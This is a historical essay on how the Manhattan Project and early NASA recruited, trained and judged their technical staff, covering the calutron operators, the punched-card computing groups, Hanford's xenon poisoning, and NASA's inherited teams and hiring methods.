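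This reorganization is good evidence that the staff could adapt. Hawkins wrote that the chemists and physicists freed by the end of work on the plutonium gun were "readily absorbed" into implosion. Unlike new recruits, they already knew the project and were known to the people who would direct them. But the new divisions soon grew to several times their initial size, so transfers within the laboratory could not supply everyone they needed.

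### The shortage of late 1944

The laboratory was especially short of physicists that autumn. According to Atomic Archive's *Taking Care of Business*, Conant sent as many scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge as those sites could spare, hired every civilian machinist he could get, and arranged for more SED men. In Hawkins's account of the same effort, Bacher, Donald Shane (the new personnel director) and the head of the shops visited other parts of the project and brought back many civilian scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge, as well as technically trained soldiers from Oak Ridge and a project laboratory in New York.

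Chicago could probably spare people because much of its work on the Hanford reactors was finished. Though these scientists came late to Los Alamos, they had already done related work for the same employer, and former colleagues could vouch for them. British scientists had been joining the laboratory in a similar way since December 1943. Its resident British staff included seven experimental nuclear physicists, five theorists, five specialists in explosives and two in electronics.

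Groves and Conant also found experienced people for work that the physicists knew little about. Hartley Rowe, the chief engineer of the United Fruit Company, arrived in November 1944 to manage the change from laboratory models to production. That month Oppenheimer also approached a rocket team at the California Institute of Technology, which had almost finished its own research program. The team took on detonators, fuses and drop tests. Because it had its own laboratories and purchasing staff, hiring it gave the project a working organization without worsening the housing shortage at Los Alamos.

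### How well the later arrivals worked

The records are most detailed for machinists. In August 1944 Shane surveyed the shops, found low morale caused by inconsistent pay, and proposed raising some wages and dismissing men whose work was below standard. In early November six teams went out to recruit replacements and additional workers. By January, a third of the 219 men recruited in November and December had left. Well over half of those had resigned, ostensibly because of living conditions. The laboratory had housed them in uncomfortable dormitories without their families and paid them an extra $100 a month in return.

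Hawkins reports that a second drive in February 1945 found better machinists and lost fewer of them than the first, although later recruits should be worse if an employer hires the best candidates first. He credits more experienced recruiters, more careful selection, a better labor market and improved facilities. Comparing two drives can't separate these causes, but it shows that the quality of later recruits depended on how the laboratory hired and housed them as well as on how many it had already taken.

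Shane and Hawkins judged the soldiers differently. In January 1945 Shane asked the District to let him pay more civilians above the minimum rate. He argued that the shops had received relatively young and inexperienced soldiers, so he needed highly skilled civilians for the responsible positions. Hawkins, writing in 1946, called the soldier machinists excellent and perhaps slightly better on average than the civilians. Each had a reason to favor the view he gave, since Shane was arguing for money and Hawkins had been responsible for military personnel matters under Shane. Both could also be right, because Shane was describing the soldiers' experience and Hawkins was judging their work.

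The shops' output slightly supports Hawkins's view. Outside firms failed to make the molds for casting the shaped explosives that implosion needed. The laboratory's machinists worked out a method and sent people to teach it to the manufacturers. Soldiers made up part of the shop force by then, but nobody recorded which men solved the problem.

There is much less evidence about the quality of the later scientists. Very few scientific staff left before June 1945, but that measures how willing they were to stay rather than how good they were. Some of the young soldiers went on to distinguished careers, including Val Fitch, who shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Physics. Those careers show that the Army's search found exceptional people, but they are little evidence of the average soldier's ability or the quality of anyone's work at 21.

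The official histories also depend partly on memory. Truslow explained that people had often done business orally to keep it secret and had destroyed some records, so she relied on staff who were still at Los Alamos in 1946. Hawkins had better records for pay, purchases and shop hours, but he was judging his own colleagues, within a year of the bombing. Both wrote while memories were fresh, but neither was independent.

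The clearest decline was in health monitoring. Hawkins wrote that the health group became understaffed as the laboratory expanded in the fall of 1944. It could no longer stay in personal contact with everyone doing technical work, and its records of radiation doses became less accurate, mainly where the hazards were not serious. In July 1945, after the plutonium recovery group had handled too much material, urine tests showed that four people had more plutonium in their bodies than the laboratory considered safe.

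Two serious accidents also occurred in experiments that brought nuclear material close to a chain reaction. One exposed four people to heavy radiation, and the other killed a person. Hawkins wrote that the experiments seemed so safe when people did them properly that the experimenters became overconfident. He did not blame untrained recruits.

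## 1943–1945: Giving skilled work to newly trained operators

Los Alamos could fill many of its jobs with soldiers who already had some technical training, but the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford needed far more people than the Army could find that way. In May 1945 the Manhattan District counted 68,928 people in operation and research, most of them in plants of a kind nobody had run before the war. The companies that ran the plants had no experienced operators to hire, so they made the work routine and trained people for much of it in a few weeks. Los Alamos did the same on a much smaller scale with its calculations.

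### Running the calutrons

The Y-12 electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium isotopes with calutrons, which Lawrence's laboratory had developed from the cyclotron. A calutron gave uranium particles an electric charge, accelerated them with a high voltage and sent them through a magnetic field, which bent their path into a half circle. The useful isotope, uranium-235, is about 1.3 percent lighter than uranium-238, so its particles followed a slightly tighter curve. Separate receivers at the end of the path caught the two isotopes.

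At a fixed voltage, the radius of the curve grows with the square root of the mass, so the radii for the two isotopes differed by only about 0.6 percent. In the larger calutrons, where the radius was about four feet, the two beams landed roughly six tenths of an inch apart. The radius also grows with the square root of the voltage, so a one percent drift in voltage would move a beam by about half an inch, nearly the whole gap between the isotopes. Somebody therefore had to watch the meters and correct the settings all the time.

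Only people with doctorates had been allowed to run the cyclotrons at Berkeley, according to an account on Y-12's website. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves from 1943, worried that the new plant might need hundreds or thousands of PhDs (ANS Nuclear Cafe, *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project*, 2025). Tennessee Eastman instead hired young women from the surrounding region, mostly high school graduates, and trained them for about three weeks.

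The company taught each woman one operation. She sat at the control panel of a single calutron, and when a needle moved too far she turned a knob by the amount she had learned. The knobs and meters had code letters instead of names, so she could learn that one reading should rise with another without knowing what either measured. If she couldn't bring a needle back, she called someone. Her training included a false explanation of the plant, which the instructors presented as classified. In one version, the plant made a catalyst for gasoline that would help bombers fly farther.

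In *Graydon Whitman's Interview*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, recorded in 2005, Whitman describes working as a foreman at Y-12. He was a 24-year-old mechanical engineer in the Army's Special Engineer Detachment, and his training took two weeks, part of which he spent learning the code. On each eight-hour shift he oversaw 48 calutrons, fifty women, a forelady who directed them, five men who started up the machines, and electricians. The women monitored the calutrons, and other staff started, tested and rebuilt them. Each calutron ran for only about thirty days before a crew had to take it out, rebuild it and start it again.

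Specialists, some from Lawrence's laboratory, supported the foremen. Clarence Larson, a chemist from Berkeley, headed Tennessee Eastman's technical staff. According to the introduction to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Clarence Larson’s Interview*, he designed a process to recover uranium stuck to the walls of the receivers. In 1944 the Navy also lent the District up to 145 officers trained in engineering, chemistry or physics. They filled posts in the operating plants and elsewhere until the District found civilians to replace them.

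### The contest with Lawrence's scientists

The best-known story about the calutron operators is that they beat Lawrence's scientists in a contest. Lawrence had come to Oak Ridge with about twenty people from Berkeley, who ran each new unit until they understood how to operate it and then handed it over to Tennessee Eastman. Nichols noticed that the women operators' units produced more than those run by Lawrence's people. When Lawrence replied that his people weren't trying, Nichols told him to make them try, and the women still produced more.

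The story seems to come from Nichols himself. The earliest easily found version is in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols’s Interview*, a conversation with the journalist Stephane Groueff on 5 January 1965, about twenty years after the event. Nichols explained the result by the operator's willingness to do as she was told: she "was perfectly content to follow instructions". In his account, she turned the knob and went back to her knitting, while a PhD wondered why the needle had moved and "would start fiddling", in effect, with a machine that was working.

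In that interview Nichols gave no output figures and didn't say how long the contest lasted or how many machines it involved. In some later versions, Lawrence agreed to a week-long race. In his 1987 memoir, Nichols wrote that the women won because they "were trained like soldiers", and ANS Nuclear Cafe prints that explanation directly after his words from 1965, as if both came from one recollection. The Department of Energy presents the contest as proof that the women were more effective than the scientists. These retellings probably all rest on Nichols's word, so having several of them adds little evidence.

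His account is good evidence that something like this happened, but he wasn't careful about details. He told Groueff that the operators' average education was below eighth grade, which is hard to reconcile with other accounts, which describe them as high school graduates. He was also proud of the program, which he called "a beautiful training job".

The comparison that started the argument was unfair to the scientists. They were running the newest units, which still had faults to find, while the women had units that already worked. Nichols didn't say whether the two sides had similar machines in the contest that followed. Short-term output also doesn't measure all of the scientists' work. Someone who stops to find out why a needle moved will produce less uranium that day, but may find a fault that affects every machine in the building.

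The contest suggests that newly trained people could run a working calutron at least as well as its inventors could. The evidence that they ran it well enough is stronger, because Tennessee Eastman kept them at the controls for the rest of the war.

The plant's total output is a poor guide to the operators' skill. In the second part of his National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Nichols explained that the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb went through two other kinds of plant before it reached the calutrons. Those plants had already raised its share of uranium-235, and the calutrons could not have made enough on their own. The target also changed in March or April 1945, when, as Whitman recalled, a colonel told the foremen to increase output and accept lower quality.

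### Dividing a calculation at Los Alamos

The theorists at Los Alamos had to predict how a ball of metal would behave during an implosion. They could write down the equations but couldn't solve them with algebra, so they needed people to work out the numbers step by step. At first, a group with mechanical desk calculators did this work. Many of its members were women, including wives of the scientists.

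The usual method for such a problem is to divide the ball into thin shells and follow them through many short steps of time. In a simplified version, one step for one boundary between shells goes like this:

1. Find the difference between the pressures on the two sides of the boundary.
2. Multiply it by the boundary's area and divide by the mass it has to move, which gives the acceleration.
3. Multiply the acceleration by the length of the time step and add the result to the boundary's speed.
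4. Multiply the new speed by the time step and add the result to the boundary's radius.
5. Cube the new radius.
6. Subtract the cubed radius of the next boundary inward, which gives a number proportional to the volume of the shell between them.
7. Use the new volume to find the density, and look up the matching pressure in a table.

Suppose a shell starts with an inner radius of 9 and an outer radius of 10. The cubes of these radii are 729 and 1,000, which differ by 271. If the boundaries move in to 8.9 and 9.8, the cubes are about 705 and 941, which differ by 236. The same material fills 13 percent less space, so its density rises by about 15 percent. The people doing the arithmetic then repeat all seven operations for every other boundary before anyone can begin the next moment.

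At Los Alamos, physicists chose the steps of a calculation, and workers could carry them out without knowing physics. *Los Alamos from Below*, a lecture Feynman gave in 1975, describes a room of women who each had a calculator and did one operation. One only multiplied, another only added, and another only cubed the number on an index card and passed the card on. Feynman said this was much faster than having each person do every step. It also let the physicists find mistakes in their sequence of steps before they gave it to machines. There seems to be no record of how long the women trained, but a person who only had to cube numbers could presumably learn the job in a day.

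In the spring of 1944 the laboratory received punched-card machines from IBM, of a kind normally used for accounting. Each card carried the numbers for one point in the material, and a deck of cards described the whole ball at one moment. Operators carried the deck from machine to machine to multiply, add and so on, and each trip around the room moved the calculation forward by one step. Feynman said the women had matched the speed he expected from the machines, but they got tired, while the machines could run for three shifts a day.

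### Telling the soldiers what the numbers meant

Soldiers from the SED ran the punched-card machines. The laboratory's scientists discussed their work freely with one another, but evidently not with these soldiers, who at first were not told what they were calculating. By Feynman's account, they had finished three problems in nine months when he took over the group. He thought they should know the purpose of the work, so Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers, and Feynman explained it to the soldiers in a lecture.

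Feynman recalled a complete change in the soldiers, who worked at night without supervision and invented better ways of doing the calculations. They finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate of one every three months. Feynman called the increase nearly tenfold.

The lecture can't explain the whole improvement, because other things changed at the same time. Feynman had replaced Stanley Frankel as the group's leader. He said Frankel had become absorbed in making one of the machines print tables of a mathematical function and had stopped supervising. The machines were new at the start of the nine months, so the group probably spent part of that time learning to use them. The group also began to run two or three problems at once. The adding machine had stood idle while a deck was at the multiplying machine, so the soldiers sent decks of other colors around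 behind the first. Running three decks could triple the output without anyone working faster, which would leave a threefold increase for all the other changes to explain.

On the other hand, knowing the purpose may have led the soldiers to change their methods. Feynman's best example is how they dealt with errors during an urgent calculation before the first bomb test. Each time the deck went around the room, an error spread only to the next card on each side. After five trips it had reached eleven cards, and in a deck of fifty the other 39 would still be right. The soldiers recalculated only the spoiled cards in a small deck, which went around faster, and put them back when they had caught up. When Feynman came in, alarmed by the delay, they told him to leave them alone. People who knew only which card went into which machine could hardly have worked this out.

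Nichols thought the calutron operators did well because they followed instructions without asking why, while Feynman thought the soldiers did well once they were told the reason for their work. Both could be right, because the women had a finished procedure that the plant wanted them to keep to, and the soldiers' procedure could still be improved a lot. But each man was describing his own success decades later, and neither had a comparison group.

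### DuPont's frozen designs and extra tubes

DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran Hanford, made the work of engineers, as well as operators, more routine. Physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago designed the plutonium-producing reactors, and DuPont's engineers in Wilmington, Delaware, turned the design into detailed drawings, which the physicists checked. The company then stopped accepting changes to the design, one part at a time, so that its buyers could order materials and its builders could start work. It built three large reactors to essentially the same plan, so lessons from one applied to the others.

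This often exasperated the physicists. In another interview in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's collection, given the day before the one about the calutrons, Nichols recalled Fermi complaining to Compton that DuPont was too slow and wanted everything justified. Fermi offered to do without the company, saying that if someone else hired the labor and bought the bricks, he would "tell people where to lay them". Compton half agreed and said he would back Fermi if he had someone to design the roads and waterworks. Nichols replied that he could do both, and Compton laughed and decided to stay with DuPont.

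To run Hanford, DuPont brought in many senior technical staff and supervisors from its other plants. It also trained people for Hanford at a smaller reactor at Oak Ridge, which had started in November 1943. Hanford's first large reactor started in September 1944, so some of them could have had up to ten months around a working reactor. An operator's daily work was closer to Tennessee Eastman's model. He watched gauges, including a pressure gauge for each of the tubes that carried fuel and cooling water through the reactor, and followed written procedures when a reading left its normal range.

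In the early hours of 27 September 1944, operators raised the first reactor to about 9 of the 250 megawatts it was designed for. A few hours later the power began to fall for no apparent reason, and within about a day the chain reaction had stopped. The reactor then recovered, but when the operators raised the power again, it fell again.

No procedure covered the shutdown, but Fermi was at Hanford for the start-up, and so were Crawford Greenewalt, who handled DuPont's dealings with the Chicago scientists, and John Wheeler, a physicist employed by DuPont. The timing suggested that the cause was an element the reactor was producing. When uranium splits, some of the fragments become iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon-135 in six to seven hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons more strongly than any other material then known, and half of it decays in about nine hours. While the reactor ran,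 xenon built up and absorbed the neutrons that the chain reaction needed. After the reaction stopped, the xenon decayed until the reactor could start again.

To overcome the xenon, the reactor needed more fuel than the physicists had planned. Their design had about 1,500 tubes, but DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004. The company filled the extra tubes with uranium over the following months, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945. Without those tubes, it would probably have had to run well below full power, because adding tubes to a reactor was difficult once it had become radioactive.

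It is only partly fair to tell this as a victory of cautious engineers over overconfident scientists, as people often do. George Graves, a DuPont engineer, usually gets the credit for insisting on the margin, but Wheeler had warned that some product of the reaction might absorb neutrons. Nichols thought DuPont had hired Wheeler to get firsthand information from someone loyal to the company. Nobody knew beforehand how strongly xenon-135 would absorb neutrons, so the engineers had left the margin for unknown problems in general. DuPont didn't leave a margin everywhere, since it had agreed to build four reactors and later told Nichols that three would be enough.

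Other companies took much larger risks and also succeeded. Percival Keith, who led the design of the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, refused to finish a pilot plant that Groves and Nichols wanted. He argued that if every component was right, the whole plant would work, and it did. Hanford shows only that a margin in the design protected the project from a mistake that more careful hiring could not have prevented, because some of the best physicists in the world made it.

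### Turnover, absence and early failures

Short training made it easier to replace operators, which the plants had to do constantly. Y-12 had 1,152 calutrons. If Tennessee Eastman staffed every control room the way Whitman described, it needed about 1,200 women on each of three shifts, or a little over 4,000 in total to cover days off. The National Park Service (2023) puts the number of women operators at 10,000. If that is right, the company hired at least two women for every post during the war, though some of the 10,000 may have done other jobs.

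High turnover also made short training valuable. Oak Ridge's construction force was losing 17 percent of its workers a month, which implies an average stay of about six months. At that rate, three weeks of training would take up an eighth of a worker's stay, and most apprentices would leave before finishing a year's apprenticeship. Operators probably stayed longer than construction workers, who were used to moving on when a job ended, but the Manhattan District thought the isolation was especially hard on plant workers who had lived in larger cities.

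In exit interviews, one of the main complaints at both sites was the lack of ordinary town facilities. The District responded with movie houses, bowling, subsidized buses and nursery schools. It also persuaded shopkeepers in nearby towns to stay open at night, because workers were taking days off to shop or get their cars repaired. The District blamed absenteeism partly on high wartime earnings, which meant people could afford to miss a shift.

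At Hanford the chance to earn more kept people on the job. In August 1943 DuPont cut the construction week from 58 hours to 48 against Groves's advice, and turnover rose sharply among steamfitters, electricians and other scarce trades. Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September, after which turnover fell and recruiting improved. The District concluded that longer hours with more take-home pay often did more than exit interviews and recruiting campaigns. The District also let contractors pay enough to avoid being handicapped by "a poor quality of worker", which at Hanford meant paying plant workers about as much as construction workers.

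Strikes disrupted the work much less than turnover did. The District recorded 51 stoppages on its construction work up to the end of 1946, and together they took up 0.1 percent of the possible working time.

The new equipment caused delays that operator training could not have prevented. When Tennessee Eastman tried to start the first group of calutrons late in 1943, the magnets pulled the heavy vacuum tanks out of position. Dirt in the cooling oil also helped short-circuit the magnet coils, and the company had to send coils back to the manufacturer in Milwaukee. The first group did not run properly until spring 1944.

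At another point the plant was running but, in Nichols's words, there was "nothing coming out of the spout". Groves and Nichols brought in Charles Thomas, a chemist from Monsanto, to study the problem. A leading man from Eastman Kodak, the parent company, insisted that his people had the right approach and only needed more time. Thomas disagreed, and after a day of presentations Groves's scientific advisers, Conant and the physicist Richard Tolman, sided with him. Nichols remembered the Eastman man as outstanding in his field but "dead wrong". If the project had relied only on the company's own experts, it would have kept to the wrong approach for longer.

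### A measurable result and an expert on call

Making skilled work routine succeeded in these cases because operators could quickly tell when something was wrong, and someone who understood the process was close enough to take over. A calutron operator could watch her meters, and a reactor operator could see the power reading fall. In the punched-card room, staff could find a wrong number by checking a card against its neighbors or redoing the sum. The person on call didn't have to be a great scientist. Whitman had an engineering background and two weeks' training, and he could refer what he didn't understand to Tennessee Eastman's technical staff.

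The gaseous diffusion plant had miles of pipe that had to hold a vacuum, and ordinary welds were not good enough. Engineers developed better techniques, and the contractors opened a school to teach these techniques. Nichols recalled that some of the pupils had never been welders. Here too, inspectors could judge a beginner's work without knowing anything about the beginner, by checking whether the weld leaked. Work that a customer can specify and check in this way is also easier to hand to an outside company, as NASA later did with many of its routine services.

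The District met its shortage of electricians by borrowing them from other employers rather than training new ones. By June 1944 it needed 2,500 more to finish Hanford and Oak Ridge on schedule. The Under Secretary of War, Groves and the president of the electricians' union arranged for employers to lend theirs for ninety days at a time, and the District had enough within two months.

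## 1958–1966: How NASA built its engineering staff

NASA got its first engineers by taking over existing organizations. When it opened on 1 October 1958, it took in nearly 8,000 people from NACA, and within two years it had also absorbed a Navy satellite group and the Army's main rocket team. Whereas Oppenheimer had moved whole research groups to Los Alamos, NASA received whole laboratories, along with their managers, workshops and wind tunnels.

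### The groups NASA inherited

The NACA laboratories did research for the armed forces and the aircraft industry. In *Organizing for Exploration*, her introduction to a set of NASA documents, Kraemer describes them as informal places where civil servants did most of the work themselves and engineers judged one another on technical skill. She thinks these traits left the laboratories poorly prepared for the growth that followed.

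Industry had already hired away some of NACA's most experienced people. According to Levine, between January 1955 and early 1960 NACA and then NASA lost more than 250 people from the middle and upper civil service grades, half of whom had served at least eleven years. Three companies hired 73 of them. The usual raise for an executive who left was only $1,000 to $3,000 a year. The people who stayed and joined NASA may have been less in demand, or may have cared more about research than money.

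The Navy group was much smaller. In 1958, NASA took in 157 people from Vanguard, the Naval Research Laboratory's satellite project, and soon added 63 more from the same laboratory. They formed the core of the new Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. Vanguard put a satellite into orbit in March 1958, three months after its first attempt exploded on the pad in front of the press. Anyone judging the group by its output just after the explosion would have rated it poorly.

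The largest addition came in July 1960, when 5,367 civil servants transferred from the Army Ballistic Missile Agency in Huntsville, Alabama. These were von Braun's people, including the German engineers who had come to America with him, and they became the Marshall Space Flight Center. The Army traditionally developed weapons in its own arsenals, and von Braun's team wanted its own engineers to master every detail of a rocket. This habit later affected how the team dealt with contractors.

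Inherited teams could also bring expectations that NASA did not share. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology ran under contract, moved from the Army to NASA at about the same time as the Navy group. Its managers expected to take the lead in deciding what the country would explore in space, but NASA had a much smaller role in mind for them. Kraemer traces lasting ill feeling between the laboratory and NASA to this misunderstanding.

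NASA gained one useful group of engineers from Avro Canada. In February 1959 the Canadian government cancelled the company's supersonic fighter, the Arrow, and Avro dismissed most of its workforce. NASA hired about 25 of the Arrow's engineers that spring and a few more later. They joined the Space Task Group, Gilruth's team, which was developing the Mercury capsule to carry the first American into space. James Chamberlin, who had led the Arrow's technical design, became the first manager of Gemini. John Hodge became a flight director, and Owen Maynard worked on the design of the Apollo spacecraft.

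The Avro engineers were an exception to the expectation that later recruits will be worse, because they had not been available when NASA first chose its engineers. They had just worked together on one of the most advanced aircraft in the world, and they lost their jobs just when NASA needed them. NASA could not have planned for this, and no similar group seems to have come along.

### From the Space Task Group to Houston

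The Space Task Group grew faster than any of the laboratories NASA inherited. It started at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, and *Personnel Growth*, a table drawing on figures from NASA's headquarters, lists a staff of 45 in October 1958, including 35 scientists and engineers. The group became the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, which by June 1963 had a staff of 3,345, including 1,514 scientists and engineers.

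Most of that growth came after Kennedy's speech of May 1961. In June 1961 the group had 354 scientists and engineers. That number more than quadrupled in two years, doubling in a little under a year. This was somewhat slower than Los Alamos grew. But even if nobody had left, 77 percent of Houston's scientists and engineers in June 1963 would have been there for less than two years, and 47 percent for less than one.

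The same table suggests how new staff could learn from experienced ones. In July 1961, 770 NASA people were working on Mercury, nearly everyone Gilruth had. That number peaked at 850 in January 1962 and fell to 400 by July 1963, while the center as a whole almost tripled. The other 450 probably moved to Gemini and Apollo, bringing experience of designing, testing and flying a spacecraft. Running three programs in a row gave Houston a supply of people who had done similar work on a smaller scale, whereas the Manhattan Project had no earlier bomb on which to train its staff.

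The experienced staff were still outnumbered. By mid-1963, there were more than three newcomers for every scientist or engineer who had been with Gilruth in June 1961. If the quality of NASA's staff dipped, it was most likely in Houston in 1962 and 1963.

### Whether most engineers came from the founding groups

NASA as a whole grew more slowly. According to Levine, it employed 3,500 scientists and engineers in June 1960, before von Braun's people arrived, and 14,300 in June 1966. Their share of NASA's employees rose from about a third to two fifths over the same period, while contractors took on most of the other work.

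Kraemer writes that a little over 80 percent of NASA's engineers and scientists during the 1960s and 1970s had experience working with NACA, the Army agency or the Navy organizations. If she is right, NASA solved much of its quality problem by inheriting experienced staff, and new recruits were always a small minority.

Her number probably comes from a footnote in the same work. At the end of 1960, the old NACA laboratories accounted for 49 percent of NASA's employees and von Braun's center for 33 percent, a total of 82 percent. But these figures cover all employees, including mechanics and clerks, and date from before the Apollo hiring began.

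Levine's figures can be used to estimate the largest share of the later staff that could have come from the founding groups. The estimate assumes that all 5,800 scientists and engineers on the staff in June 1961 came from those groups and that none of them ever left. Both assumptions are too generous, so the actual share must have been lower.

| June | Scientists and engineers at NASA | Highest possible share from the founding groups |
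|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 5,800 | 100% |
| 1962 | 8,200 | 71% |
| 1963 | 11,000 | 53% |
| 1964 | 12,400 | 47% |
| 1965 | 13,500 | 43% |
| 1966 | 14,300 | 41% |

The share fell below 80 percent within a year. Some later recruits might have worked for the Army or Navy groups without joining NASA in the original transfers, but counting them would not bring the share back to 80 percent. Even if they made up 40 percent of everyone added after June 1961, far more than is likely, the share in 1966 would be only about 64 percent.

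Kraemer may be right in a looser sense. Houston and the launch center in Florida got their first staff from Langley and the Army agency, so by the mid-1960s nearly all of NASA's engineers probably worked at centers that people from the founding groups had started. They could have learned those groups' habits without having belonged to them. But this is a claim about culture, which percentages can't measure.

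Even the lower share is quite high for such fast growth. In 1963 NASA may have had about one veteran for each newcomer, and many of the newcomers had worked elsewhere. The risk to staff quality was much greater in Houston, where fewer than one in four were veterans.

### Paying for senior people

NASA's leaders worried most about the top of the organization, where government pay was furthest below industry's. Since 1949, Congress had let NACA fill a few posts at higher salaries, and by 1958 the limit was ninety. The law that created NASA let the Administrator appoint up to 260 people outside civil service rules and pay scales. But on the day NASA opened, the Comptroller General, who audited federal spending for Congress, ruled that NACA's earlier posts counted toward the 260.

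The ceiling on these excepted positions rose to 290 in June 1960, mainly to make room for von Braun's senior staff, and to 425 in October 1961 for the Moon landing. A year later Webb asked for 750. The Bureau of the Budget, which controlled agencies' requests on the President's behalf, refused in July 1963, and the number stayed at 425. (Kraemer gives 525, but Levine dates each increase and describes the refusal, so his figure is more likely to be right.)

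The Bureau told NASA to instead use the Salary Reform Act of 1962, which let agencies fill scientific and research posts in the highest grades without counting them against a quota, as long as the Civil Service Commission approved each one. The act also raised pay in the top civil service grade from $18,500 to $20,000, after studies found federal salaries so far behind private ones that the White House asked a group of consultants, including Webb, to check the comparisons. By the middle of 1966 NASA had just over 700 people in the top three grades.

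Neither method was as useful to Webb as excepted positions had been at first. Levine explains that Webb and his predecessor, Keith Glennan, saw these positions as a personal resource for shaping the agency, since only the Administrator could create one or change who held it. He could use one to hire an executive quickly. But from about 1962, the centers and program offices began to treat the positions they held as their own and refilled them when someone left. A 1964 law then listed the most senior positions by title, so NASA had to ask Congress before making major changes to them.

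The Civil Service Commission also grew less willing to approve new senior posts. In August 1966 its chairman, John Macy, wrote to Webb that he found the increase in these posts since 1962 hard to justify when NASA's program wasn't changing much. NASA argued that it needed more skilled people because the amount of equipment they had to use was still growing. One of Macy's senior staff thought NASA's top posts had "the least water in them" of any agency's. This is a rare outside judgment, but it was about the need for the jobs rather than how well people did them.

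### How Webb judged his managers

In his foreword to Rosholt (1966), *An Administrative History of NASA, 1958-1963*, Webb described how he evaluated senior staff with his two deputies, Hugh Dryden, the former director of NACA, and Robert Seamans, who ran NASA's daily operations. For each competitively negotiated contract worth $5 million or more, the board that had evaluated the bids had to present its findings to all three in person and answer detailed questions. Webb wrote that this helped them choose contractors and also showed them how well their own people reasoned.

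He also avoided settling people into fixed jobs too early. From 1961 the heads of NASA's centers dealt directly with Seamans until the three leaders had judged what each senior person could do. The leaders didn't settle on a more permanent arrangement until November 1963. Rosholt thought they should have reduced the number of people reporting to Seamans much sooner. Webb disagreed in the foreword, though he was defending his own decision.

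Webb distrusted formal systems for choosing executives. In November 1965 a task force proposed a central office under Seamans to manage the recruitment and promotion of NASA's senior managers. It had not consulted Webb, and he rejected the plan. He asked how NASA could have done more to recruit people like George Mueller, an engineer from industry who had taken over the Office of Manned Space Flight in 1963. Levine concludes that the plan would have relied more on a system than on the judgment of top managers.

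Two decades after Oppenheimer drew up his list, Webb, who led a much larger organization, also chose senior people by personal judgment. He had better evidence than acquaintance alone, because he had watched many of them defend their decisions. But he pointed to the executives who had succeeded, and a fair test would also count those who hadn't. He acknowledged in the foreword that NASA had trouble recruiting and integrating high-level executives, and that some would leave depending on how they performed.

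### NASA's own examination

Below the top ranks, headquarters left most hiring to the centers, and the agency's personnel office had little control over it. According to a complaint in one internal report, the head of that office could apparently discuss personnel with a center's deputy or assistant director but not with the director himself. Levine thinks this lack of interference helped NASA build its staff successfully. Those who did the hiring also had to work with the people they chose.

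Most federal agencies had to hire from lists of candidates who had passed general civil service examinations. In 1962 the Civil Service Commission let NASA use its own examination for jobs in aerospace technology. NASA's staff wrote much of it, administered it and graded it. They could add specialties as the work changed, and the examiners had some discretion in interpreting the requirements. One part covered the administration of research and development. Candidates for that work needed a suitable education and had to show that they understood how research organizations operated.

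According to Levine, NASA could fill almost all its professional jobs this way, and the examination and the excepted positions together gave the agency almost complete control over whom it hired, more than any other agency had. NASA officials, who ran the examination, praised it as an advance in selection.

Because only NASA used its examination, we can't use it to compare NASA's recruits with engineers who went to Boeing or stayed at the Navy's laboratories. The Army's classification test at least lets us compare the men of the Special Engineer Detachment with other soldiers. NASA's examination may have improved hiring a great deal, but we can't tell from it whether the recruits of 1965 were as good as those of 1962.

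### Officers on loan

NASA also borrowed people from the military, as Los Alamos had. Los Alamos had needed junior scientists and machinists, but NASA was short of people who had run large development projects. Almost the only people with that experience were the officers who had developed the country's missiles and other weapons.

In April 1959, President Eisenhower approved an agreement under which military officers on loan to NASA usually came for three years and could stay for a fourth. NASA reimbursed the armed services for the officers' salaries, and NASA supervisors wrote their performance reports. The number of officers at NASA rose from 77 in late 1960 to 161 two years later and 323 by the end of 1966, which was still under one percent of its staff. The officers didn't count toward the Bureau of the Budget's limit on the number of NASA employees.

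Many of these officers held influential posts. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the development of the Minuteman missile, directed the Apollo program from 1964 to 1969. Others ran the lunar module program and Marshall's dealings with industry. In 1964 NASA sent the Air Force a list of jobs it wanted officers to fill, and Kraemer's summary of the list includes six posts in configuration management, the control of changes to a design. NACA's researchers had rarely needed this skill, so NASA relied on Air Force officers for it while its own people learned.

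NASA depended on the services' goodwill to borrow officers, and the services had reason to resent lending them. Many officers resigned their commissions at the end of their tours and went to work in industry. People in the services commonly said that when they lent NASA an outstanding senior officer, they never saw him again. NASA feared that the services would suddenly call officers back for the war in Vietnam. From 1966 it tried to find a civilian before asking for an officer, and by then it had more experienced managers of its own.

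### Where the recruits came from

A NASA staff study recorded where newly hired scientists and engineers had been before. Levine's table, which draws on it, gives these percentages:

| Source | 1961–62 | 1963–64 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 32.4% | 40.8% |
| Federal government | 40.1% | 28.9% |
| Colleges and universities | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Other | 3.7% | 7.0% |

Industry and government together supplied about 70 percent of recruits in both periods, and only about one in five was a graduating student. NASA therefore grew mainly by hiring people who had already held technical jobs, although the study doesn't measure how good they had been at them. Most of this growth took staff from other employers.

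The shift from government to industry is harder to interpret. NASA might have already hired the most suitable people from other federal agencies, or better pay after 1962 might have made it more attractive to engineers in industry. Levine's dates also seem inconsistent, since the study he cites covered October 1962 to September 1964. If his 1961–62 column really covers the year beginning in October 1962, both columns fall after the pay act, and we can learn little about the act's effect by comparing them.

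Someone hired from the "federal government" could also have been doing NASA's work already. *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* (Fries, 1992), a book of interviews, includes an engineer called Hank Smith, who took a degree in civil engineering in 1962 and joined the Army Corps of Engineers, which was designing NASA's launch facilities in Florida. After about a year in the Corps's local office, he moved to NASA in March 1964 as a facilities engineer. NASA had hired him from another agency, but he continued the same kind of work on the same site.

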